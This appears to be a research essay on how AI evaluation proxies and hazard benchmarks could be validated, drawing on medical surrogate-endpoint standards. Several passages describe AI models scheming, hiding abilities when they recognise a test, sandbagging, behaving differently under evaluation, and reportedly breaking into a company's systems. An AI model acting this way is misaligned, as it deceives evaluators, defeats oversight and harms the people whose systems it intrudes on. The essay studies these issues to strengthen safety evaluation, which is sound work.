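Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes in public data from Upworthy, a website that randomly assigned visitors to different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The cut-off for shipping was 134 points, and the largest possible change is 100, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test, as intended for a poor surrogate. Headlines are a weak test of evals in general, because one that withholds information may attract more clicks than a clear one.

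A team at Meta had more success with an eval designed to predict the outcome of interest. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They applied it to each new version's answers on the same 4,832 examples and converted the scores into predicted effects on a week's engagement. They then froze the conversion formula and checked its predictions against 113 later comparisons between versions from eight experiments.

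The predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects the method found. The calibrated predictions scored 81.1% and never predicted an effect in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw scores had an F1 of 34.3% and gave the wrong direction 31 times.

Comparisons within an experiment can share a version, so 113 overstates the independent evidence. Agreement was also weaker when both versions used models of the same capability tier, as one would expect from the pooling problem. Li and colleagues recommend using their method to choose which changes to test first, and still rely on the experiment before launch.

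### Why a proxy in use needs random audits

Once a developer ships high-scoring changes on eval scores alone, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. It no longer measures outcomes for the high-scoring changes, so it cannot tell whether high scores still predict good outcomes. They may stop doing so if staff find ways to raise the score without helping users.

Schultzberg simulated such a break, after which eval gains beyond 2 points were associated with worse outcomes. The share of bad releases rose to 31%, above the promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the developer also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it shipped, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 decision rounds after the break.

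These random audits are like confirmatory trials, but they cover only a sample of decisions. The selection has to be random because staff who chose the audits might pick the changes they felt surest about. An audit can run alongside the release without delaying it, though a small share of users keep the old version. The 40% rate suits the simulated company, but how much auditing other developers need is still unknown.

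### Calibrating a cheap judge

A developer without a long record of A/B tests may still be able to afford some trusted ratings. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a method with four steps:

1. A cheap AI judge scores every answer.
2. A trusted but expensive rater scores a small random sample of the same answers.
3. The developer uses this sample to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into predicted trusted scores, preferably allowing for the length of the answer, since AI judges tend to favour long ones.
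4. For each new system, the developer obtains another 50 to 200 trusted scores and tests whether the curve still predicts them correctly on average.

The last step relies on a simple identity:

average trusted score = average predicted score + average (trusted score − predicted score).

If the final term is zero for a new system, the curve gives the right average for that system, whatever the reason. Otherwise, the developer must fit a new curve or decline to report a figure. This requirement is much weaker than Prentice's criterion, and the developer can test it with a small sample. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a curve could pass this test while overrating the system's medical answers and underrating its legal ones.

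Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five systems' answers to each of 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. With trusted scores for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for trusted scores on every answer. Across all the sample sizes and shares of trusted scores they tried, it ranked an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

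Calibration improved the rankings only modestly, because the judge's raw scores already ordered about 91% of pairs correctly. It improved the estimates of each system's quality far more. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The researchers fitted the curve on one system and checked it on the other four. It passed the check on a copy of the first system, on a larger model, and on a version with a different prompt. It failed on a system they had instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers, where it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without trusted scores for that system, nobody would have known that the curve no longer applied. An error that large is easy to detect, but a check with 50 labels could miss a small one.

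The experiment used two OpenAI models, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and the larger GPT-5, rather than a person, as the trusted rater. The results therefore show that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's ratings. If both models overrate confident but wrong answers, calibration preserves the mistake, as can happen when regulators confirm one surrogate with another.

A separate experiment avoided this problem by using computer programs, which can be run to see whether they work. GPT-4o mini's calibrated scores overestimated the quality of its own programs by 0.065.

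### AI stand-ins for human participants

Some companies hope to ask a language model how people would respond to a change instead of testing it on users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) tried this in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, using 417 Upworthy tests that each compared a question headline with a non-question headline. Among real readers, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The drop estimated from GPT-4o mini's predictions was 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect.

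Calibrating the predictions on human data with flexible machine-learning methods raised the estimate to between 0.072 and 0.079 points, which is still only 62 to 68% of the human effect. Persson and colleagues say that this closes the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but this overstates the result, since the shortfall may be real. They also estimated a single average effect across hundreds of tests, which is easier than predicting which individual headlines will do better.

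The method requires that Prentice's central criterion holds with the AI's prediction as the surrogate, and that AI predictions relate to human behaviour in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones (*comparability*). Researchers can partly check both conditions on past treatments, but they can't check them on a new treatment without human data. In one simulation, a method calibrated on two earlier treatments underestimated a new treatment's effect of 0.72 by 0.14, because the AI's predictions did not capture part of the effect.

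Spotify's summary, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, concludes that replacing humans with LLMs is least trustworthy for the most novel changes, where it would save the most work. New classes of drugs pose the same problem in medicine. AI evaluations have the further problem that a provider may update its model and make earlier calibration obsolete.

### What a clean test result can show

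All these methods deal with outcomes that are common enough to count, but safety evaluators often run tests in which the model produces no harmful answers. Kaur calculates how much evaluators can conclude from such a result.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p to each independent prompt. The chance that it gives none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below a tolerance φ, evaluators need

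n ≥ ln φ / ln(1 − p).

If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts, evaluators need to test 2,995 prompts to have at most a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, they need 299,572. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on it 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time for a model with a rate of 1 in 100. Benchmarks of this size can therefore detect common harms but are nearly useless for ruling out rare ones.

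If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. A million similar requests could therefore still produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. This is true in a narrow sense. If evaluators want to know whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, they should expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts at the higher rate and about three at the lower. A single harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate too, but less strongly than none would. If they want to know whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, one reproducible failure settles the question, and Kaur agrees that no clean result can.

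The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 274 independent ones.

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from a better test than from a larger one. As an invented example, say a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. To estimate the 90% in practice, evaluators would have to try the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The attackers' failure would also be weaker evidence if the model recognised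 the test and hid its ability.

A large number of prompts doesn't ensure that a test predicts behaviour in deployment. A model could respond safely to every kind of request in the test but fail on a kind that the test omits, and adding more prompts of the same kinds would not reveal the failure. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and one other, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and a benchmark of attacks should look different from ordinary use. Comparing the benchmarks with real attackers' prompts would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

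Researchers need deployment data to connect test results with deployment. Schultzberg gets the data from A/B tests and audits, Landesberg and Narayan from trusted ratings of each new system, and Persson and colleagues from human responses. Their methods work because researchers can sample the outcome the proxy stands for, or at least a rating accepted in its place, and can sample again when conditions change. Kaur's formula needs no such sample, but it bounds only the model's failure rate on prompts like those in the test.

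## Which medical validation standards can AI hazard proxies meet?

A company can check a customer-support eval against solved complaints because it has thousands of complaints. Nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks, so a biological hazard proxy can't meet any standard that requires data on the final harm. Some medical standards require less, and for others researchers could use an intermediate outcome instead, such as success in harmless laboratory work.

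### Reliable measurement

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Benchmarks can be reliable because evaluators can put the same questions to a model many times and average the scores. Laboratory studies can also use objective measurements. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an automated counter showed how many of a participant's cells were alive, and sequencing showed whether the participant had assembled the right DNA.

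A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark uses 542 prompts to test which biology requests a model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Over a month in autumn 2026, most models' scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. BioTIER measures refusals, not knowledge, so the developer may simply have adjusted a filter. Still, a score is hard to interpret without a date and a model version.

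The skill of the evaluators can matter even more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws on a security benchmark. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show the minimum a model is able to do, but not the maximum.

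Studies with human participants are harder to repeat. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic studies in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first study found a statistically significant uplift of 2.1, and the second found an uplift of 1.5 that was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues give no sample size for either study, so it is unclear whether chance explains the difference.

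Benchmarks can meet this standard now if evaluators hold the model version and testing procedure constant. They reliably measure only performance under that procedure, which may be well below what a determined user could get from the model.

### Context of use

Regulators tie a surrogate to a context of use partly because it can work for some patients with a disease but not others. *SurroPilot* (2026), which describes software for evaluating surrogates, cites cancer studies in which the relationship between surrogate and outcome varied substantially with the tumour's molecular type. For a hazard proxy, the equivalent subgroups are kinds of user, so a test on novices is weak evidence about trained virologists.

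Developers could state a context of use today. For the Active Site trial, the context would be mid-2025 models without safety filters, used for eight weeks by people with almost no laboratory experience, in a laboratory that others had equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with extra tools, such as laboratory automation software.

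In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to publish every assumption behind a safety argument, justify it to outside experts, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), which applies ideas from clinical trials to medical chatbots, offers a useful way to sort these assumptions into those that researchers can check with records of conversations and those that require real-world outcomes. For example, researchers could use conversation records to check the assumption that novices will ask the model the right questions, but they would need real-world outcomes to check the assumption that attackers will not find an easier route.

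Some current tests have no clear context. In the safety report published with its GPT-6.2 models in November, OpenAI calls two of its biology tests "internal, exploratory" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). One asks a model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. The other asks it to invent methods in computational biology, because scientific creativity might lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. That danger has no stated actor or steps. These tests resemble the FDA's candidate surrogates, which researchers may study but cannot use to support an approval.

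Developers can therefore meet this standard now, although they don't always do so. It is also the easiest to meet, because they only have to state clearly where a proxy applies, which doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

### A causal account

For a drug, a causal account explains how changing the surrogate should change the outcome, and what else the drug might do. For a hazard proxy, the threat model is a first draft of that account because it lists the steps to the harm. Researchers then have to find out how AI changes what people do at each step. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that an AI model may supply information people lack, speed up work they could do anyway, or propose an approach they would not have considered.

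One recommended study design compares people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

The recount of the cloning task shows how researchers can test a causal account. Rodriguez and colleagues had the participants' notebooks and conversations, so they could trace many failures to wrong advice. No such records exist for the stages of an attack after the laboratory, where threat models depend on specialists' judgement. Researchers can therefore test a causal account only for an intermediate outcome.

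### Ruling a danger out

The causal account matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it failed a test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this argument depends on the assumption that a system that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the dangerous one.

This assumption has the form of causal necessity, the condition that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Let Z be access to the model (1 with access, 0 without), S(Z) whether a person completes the proxy task, and T(Z) whether that person could cause the harm. For human misuse, the assumption is

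T(Z) = 1 only if S(Z) = 1.

If a novice fails the proxy task both with and without the model, then S(0) = S(1) = 0, and the assumption implies that T(0) = T(1) = 0. The model changed neither the proxy nor the danger, as causal necessity requires.

Some people can complete the proxy task without AI, so S(0) = S(1) = 1 for them. Causal necessity would then require that the model make no difference to the danger they pose, whereas Barnett and Thiergart's weaker assumption allows the model to help them with some other step. For example, a trained virologist might need no help in the laboratory but a lot of help with planning. A laboratory test could therefore rule out danger from novices but miss the uplift to experts, even if causing the harm always requires laboratory work.

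The argument also fails for novices if there is another route to the harm. Suppose that none of 1,000 novices can complete the proxy task with or without the model, but the model shows five of them a way to cause the harm without completing the task. The proxy result would not change, so relying on it would miss the increase from zero to five in the number of people who can cause the harm. Interferon-gamma similarly reduced infections without a detectable effect on bacterial killing, so relying on that surrogate would have meant losing a good drug.

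If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, a novice's failure at advanced procedures is little reassurance.

One response is to test whether a model can help with the easiest route to harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends this when arguing that a model's cyberattack risk is acceptable, because a model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible, but the easiest route for a person without AI may not be the easiest for a person with it. Evaluators may also not know the easiest route, since governments keep some attack methods secret.

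Barnett and Thiergart think necessity might be justifiable for human misuse if evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might cause harm by a method no human would use. Apollo Research's results support this concern, since some models that failed its hard precursor tests still schemed.

### Ruling a danger in

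Even if the harm requires success on the proxy, that success may not be enough to cause it. To conclude that a model has increased the danger, evaluators need something closer to causal sufficiency, meaning that changing the surrogate changes the outcome on average.

Suppose an attack requires three independent steps, and a novice without AI has a 10% chance of completing the first, a 20% chance of completing the second and no chance of completing the third. If a model raises the chance of completing the first step to 90%, the chance of a successful attack is still zero. If the chance of completing the third step were 5%, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.9%. The proxy result would be the same in both cases, even though the danger increases only in the second.

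One impossible step in an attack is enough to rule the danger out, but showing that the danger is real requires evidence about every step. This made low benchmark scores very useful to developers. In an article for METR, Luca Righetti writes that companies could rely on low scores until AI systems began to outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score removes the simplest argument that an attack is unlikely, but it does not show that an attack is likely.

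Completing a task shows that a model can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but the problems an attacker faces don't come from a standard set.

### Individual-level surrogacy

Researchers could test individual-level surrogacy for AI by giving participants written problems after a few weeks with or without a model, then checking whether their scores explained the model's effect on their laboratory work. Nobody appears to have done this at scale. Zhang and colleagues tested written problems and Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, but with different participants.

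Such a study is feasible, so AI hazard proxies can meet this standard for an intermediate outcome. The study would need more successes than the nine in the Active Site trial, and a measure that AI can change. In the trial's internet group, participants with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95), and the estimate in the AI group was similar. But participants had this ability before the trial, so it cannot explain the effect of AI access.

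A model's score when tested alone cannot meet the standard even in principle, because the score is the same for everyone who uses the model and so cannot explain why one person succeeds and another fails.

### Trial-level surrogacy

The two studies of novices provide one pair of effects. AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 in the Zhang study and the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by about 0.78 in the Hong trial. This pair gives only one point on the kind of graph that Buyse and colleagues use, which is not enough to determine a line.

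Suppose a new model multiplies the odds of a right answer by 10. The predicted effect in the laboratory depends entirely on the slope that researchers assume, measured here on a logarithmic scale:

| Assumed slope | Predicted odds ratio in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 |

All three lines fit the existing data perfectly, yet one predicts no benefit and another a large one. The point itself is also uncertain.

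Researchers would need many more pairs. In the simulations by Gillhaus and colleagues, a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.95 needed about 25 trials for an 80% chance of meeting IQWiG's standard. Running 25 laboratory trials at two a year would take more than 12 years and, if each cost as much as the first, about $48 million. Testing several models in each trial would be faster, but the results would provide less information than separate trials because they would share the same tasks, laboratory and internet-only group. Hospitals in the ovarian cancer analysis also provided less information than separate trials.

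Vaccaro and colleagues propose a quicker method. Researchers would describe each task by features such as the expertise and time it requires, then use these features to calculate how similar tasks are. Before applying a proxy to a dangerous task, they would check that it predicts performance on similar safe tasks with an R² above 0.25. A more detailed version of the method sets the threshold at a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. IQWiG would reject a surrogate at either threshold if the validation study was highly reliable. A low threshold may be acceptable for deciding which models need further testing, but not for concluding that a model is safe.

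The worked example gives a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target an 88% chance of being valid. The constants in the formula are invented for illustration, and they would also give a task with no similarity to the target a 68% chance. Researchers still need data from real pairs of tasks to estimate these constants, and none of those pairs could include an actual attack.

Trial-level surrogacy is therefore reachable only for an intermediate outcome, and evaluators are still far from it.

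### Is each new model like a new class of drug?

Even a well-supported line might not apply to the next model. The Active Site trial had this problem before it ended, because the treatment changed while Hong and colleagues were measuring its effect. They gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session.

The 2026 models avoid several of the earlier mistakes. If bad advice was the main obstacle in the cloning task, these models might greatly increase success in the laboratory while barely raising scores on a benchmark where earlier models were already near the top. A line fitted to the earlier models would then underestimate the danger.

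The comparison with drugs may exaggerate the problem, though. A new class of drug may act on the body by a different mechanism, but successive chatbots help people in much the same way, by answering questions and commenting on photographs. A bigger change would come from systems that do the work themselves. Turner describes a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. If such a system controlled real equipment, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less.

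Researchers could test whether a new model behaves like the earlier ones by predicting the result of each laboratory trial before it starts. A result well outside the prediction interval would be a reason to treat the model as a new class.

### The broken chain from laboratory to harm

Suppose that researchers eventually show that benchmarks predict laboratory success. They would still not know whether laboratory success predicts harm, and a strong first link doesn't make up for a weak second one. If the correlation between benchmark and laboratory effects is r₁ and the correlation between laboratory effects and harm is r₂, the correlation between benchmark effects and harm can be anywhere within

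r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

With r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.5, the benchmark's correlation with harm could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so it might predict harm very well or slightly in the wrong direction. The correlation is certain to be positive only if r₁ and r₂ are both positive and their squares add up to more than 1. The breast cancer trials show how such a chain can fail, since tumour response closely predicted progression-free survival but neither reliably predicted overall survival.

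Nobody knows r₂ for biology. Researchers could make the laboratory trial more realistic by asking people to set up a laboratory and produce a harmless virus from start to finish. This would add one link to the chain, but the chain would still end well before an attack.

The remaining evidence consists of forecasts. Most of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success in the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to build a complete virus over several months, but they saw a weaker connection with the risk of an outbreak. After learning the trial's results, they lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to build a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. These answers are useful for planning, but they cannot validate the link because they predict an outcome that nobody has observed.

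### What real intrusions add in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity evaluators can measure something closer to the harm itself, because they can copy a computer network and let a model attack the copy. This requires much the same actions as a real attack but harms no one.

Goemans and colleagues build their safety case on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the attacker must find text hidden in a computer system. To learn what the scores mean, they want evaluators to give the same exercises to people of different skill levels who can use only the internet. If a non-expert with the model still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice without it, that is evidence that the model doesn't provide the uplift in question. They acknowledge that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

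Evaluators also have some real outcomes, such as the July 2026 incident that Musheno describes, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. One such intrusion is enough to disprove a claim that a model cannot break into a real company. If the model had earlier failed a test, the intrusion also disproves the assumption that a model must pass that test to be capable of such an attack.

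Incidents are much less useful for estimating a slope. Researchers would need to know how often models with different scores had a chance to break in and did not, and how many intrusions nobody noticed. Developers may put the strongest safeguards on the models with the highest scores, which could make a high score look safe. The rate of intrusions also depends on defenders, who can use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

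Goemans and colleagues include real-world outcomes in the safety case. Developers would monitor for new kinds of attack after release, revise their argument if they found one, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This resembles monitoring approved drugs for side effects. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could spread faster than developers respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The approach is much weaker for biology because the first outcome observed might be a catastrophe.

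Cybersecurity proxies can therefore come closer to meeting several standards, particularly for familiar, frequent attacks. The advantage is smaller for the rare, severe attacks on critical infrastructure that Goemans and colleagues use as their example.

### Righetti's twice-yearly trials

Researchers cannot run a true confirmatory trial for a biological hazard proxy, because the outcome they would have to measure is an attack. As a substitute, Righetti proposes that they run a randomised trial about twice a year, and more often later, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. These trials would be independent of any model release. Developers would continue to run the benchmarks on every model, since they typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

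Righetti argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than funding. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively inexpensive. But given how long the first trial took, running two a year would require several teams or a much faster process. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their funding or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

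The proposal applies only where developers can meaningfully reverse a release. If a company keeps control of a model and a trial later finds substantial uplift, it can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes irreversible releases, such as models with publicly downloadable weights, and cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Companies would also need to have their safeguards ready in advance, since they can't quickly reverse a release if they first have to spend months building a filter.

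Reversibility is also limited because tightening a filter stops a user from getting more help but doesn't remove the knowledge the user has already gained.

The proposal resembles accelerated approval, with some important differences:

| | Accelerated approval | Righetti's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early decision | The FDA allows a company to sell a drug because it improves a surrogate | A developer releases a model on the basis of benchmark results |
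| Later trial | Tests that drug | Tests a selection of models, to check the benchmarks |
| What the trial measures | Ideally survival or symptoms, but often another surrogate | Performance on harmless tasks |
| After a bad result | The FDA can withdraw the drug | The developer can tighten its safeguards |
| If the trial is late | The FDA can act against the company | No penalty proposed |

Righetti's trials check the benchmarks, so a company could release a model without ever including it in a trial. The trials are therefore more like the studies that validate a surrogate than like a confirmatory trial of a particular drug. The FDA's experience also suggests that they would fall behind schedule. Drug companies have often finished their trials late despite a legal duty to run them, and AI developers would have no such duty.

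### Do models change faster than trials finish?

A laboratory trial will be out of date when it ends if its purpose is to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

The objection that trial results go out of date is weaker when a trial's purpose is to check a benchmark. A result for an old model still helps show how benchmark scores relate to trial results, just as trials of old drugs help validate a surrogate for new ones. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers recruit new participants as companies release new models. They would have to keep recruiting an internet-only group too, because search engines and people's skills change.

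The size of the trials would limit what they could detect. If 6.6% of the internet group succeed, as in the first trial, researchers need more than 400 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. They need only about 55 per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Regular trials of about 75 people per group could therefore detect a very large increase fairly reliably, but would usually miss a doubling.

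A more serious version of the objection is that benchmarks change too quickly. Once models approach the maximum score on a test, developers need a harder one, and the new test has no history of laboratory comparisons. Each replacement could put researchers back to a single data point relating test scores to laboratory results.

They could avoid some of this loss by keeping the models from earlier trials and running each new benchmark on them. Brody and colleagues did something similar when they measured proteins in stored blood from the torcetrapib trial. With old models available, a new benchmark could start with a data point from every past trial, though it would still be untested on models that help people in new ways.

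### The verdicts

| Standard | Biological hazard proxies | What cybersecurity can add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable measurement | Met now, for a fixed model and procedure | Little; the same limits apply |
| Causal account | Reachable for an intermediate outcome only | Investigations of real intrusions |
| Individual-level surrogacy | Reachable for an intermediate outcome only, and not with the score of a model alone | Realistic attacks on copied networks |
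| Trial-level surrogacy | Reachable for an intermediate outcome only; one rough comparison so far | More realistic outcomes, and real incidents that can disprove a proxy |
| Context of use | Met now, if developers state it | Threat models based on past attacks |
| Confirmatory trials | Out of reach; laboratory trials are a partial substitute | Monitoring of real attacks after release |

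## What do the medical failures warn about relying on AI hazard proxies?

Developers have to decide whether to release models long before anyone can validate a hazard proxy. In the meantime, a proxy can mislead them in three ways, each with a precedent in medicine.

| Error | What happens | Medical precedent | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The score rises, but another bottleneck still prevents the harm | HDL cholesterol rose and patients did not benefit | Restricting a useful model for nothing |
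| False reassurance | The score is low, but the harm has another route | Interferon-gamma prevented infections without a detectable effect on bacterial killing | Releasing a dangerous model |
| False repair | A mitigation lowers the score but not the hazard | Drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and more patients died | Releasing a model because it seems fixed |

The medical analogy for false alarms is loose, because a disease can harm patients through several parallel paths, while the steps of an attack happen in sequence. But in both cases, the surrogate can change a lot while the outcome barely changes.

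Any argument that a model is safe because it fails the proxy tasks risks false reassurance. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, say the model should fail even after training on those tasks. The developer also has to argue that its red team, the people who look for ways to cause a catastrophe with the model, is about as good at finding them as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect this claim to be hard to justify.

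### Why false repair most resembles the heart drugs

Evaluators testing a new model only observe its score, whereas a developer who adds a mitigation and checks that the score has fallen has changed it on purpose and infers that the hazard has changed too. Cardiologists made the same inference about the drugs encainide and flecainide, with fatal results. A hazard proxy could likewise rank unprotected models perfectly and still be useless for judging a filter that catches only the test's own wording.

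The heart drugs killed patients directly, whereas a failed mitigation usually leaves the hazard unchanged. The danger comes from what the developer does next, such as dropping other safeguards or publishing the model's weights so that anyone can run it.

### Knowledge removal and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning is a mitigation that alters a trained model so that it can no longer answer questions about a hazardous subject. Researchers often judge the result by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions, although *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes a version with 3,668. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but safe enough to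 publish.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. They are more confident about low scores, which they think probably mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help make one.

Their removal method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% in one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% in a larger one. Guessing among four answers would give 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

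k + (1 − k)/4.

By this formula, the smaller model's knowledge of the answers fell from about 54% to about 6%, and the larger model's from 68% to 8%.

Li and colleagues also tested both models on 122 biology questions they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. Both scored about as well on these as on the public questions before the removal, and about as badly afterwards. The removal method had not used the test questions, either. This is good evidence that it did more than lower scores on one particular test.

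But they showed only that scores on one set of questions predict scores on another, much as tumour response predicted progression-free survival. They did not test whether people using the altered models were less able to complete a task, so their claim that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use goes too far. They also note that people with little skill can find some of the biology in routine online sources, so a user might look up what the model no longer provides.

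The removal also greatly reduced the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. In 2024 Li and colleagues could not recover the removed knowledge in their tests. Knowledge that other popular methods seemed to have removed has since proved recoverable, according to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025).

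Researchers still measure success by the score. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of "stronger forgetting". *SAUL* (2026) tuned every method it compared until its average score was close to 25%, which left the methods within half a percentage point of each other. It then compared how much general knowledge each method had preserved and found wide differences.

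This resembles the design of CAST, which randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed. When every method or patient has a good surrogate result, the surrogate can't show which ones are safe. CAST then counted deaths. The equivalent for unlearning would be to count how many people complete a harmless task with each altered model, whereas a test of general knowledge measures only how much less useful the mitigation makes the model for ordinary users.

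In a hypothetical example of what such a count could reveal, a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model, and three groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task.

| | Internet only | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on hazard-related questions | – | 80% | 40% |
| Novices who complete the task | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Uplift | – | 2 | 2 |

The score falls by half, but task success and uplift don't change. Perhaps the original model helped mainly by looking at photographs and spotting mistakes, an ability the removal left intact, and the novices found the missing facts online. A developer who saw only the first row would report a large reduction in hazard.

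Checking a mitigation this way requires a large trial. Even if the mitigation removed the whole benefit, lowering success from 20% back to 10%, researchers would need about 265 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as the Active Site trial had.

### When a model recognises the test

A score can also change because behaviour changes only around the time of measurement. A patient who took blood pressure pills only in the days before each clinic visit would have excellent readings and nearly the same risk of stroke. Similarly, an AI model's score can mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves differently than in ordinary use. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which Barnett and Thiergart call sandbagging, or behave unusually well on a test of conduct.

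The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI published the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), together with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

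The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that Anthropic has published too little about the latter. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a grader found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

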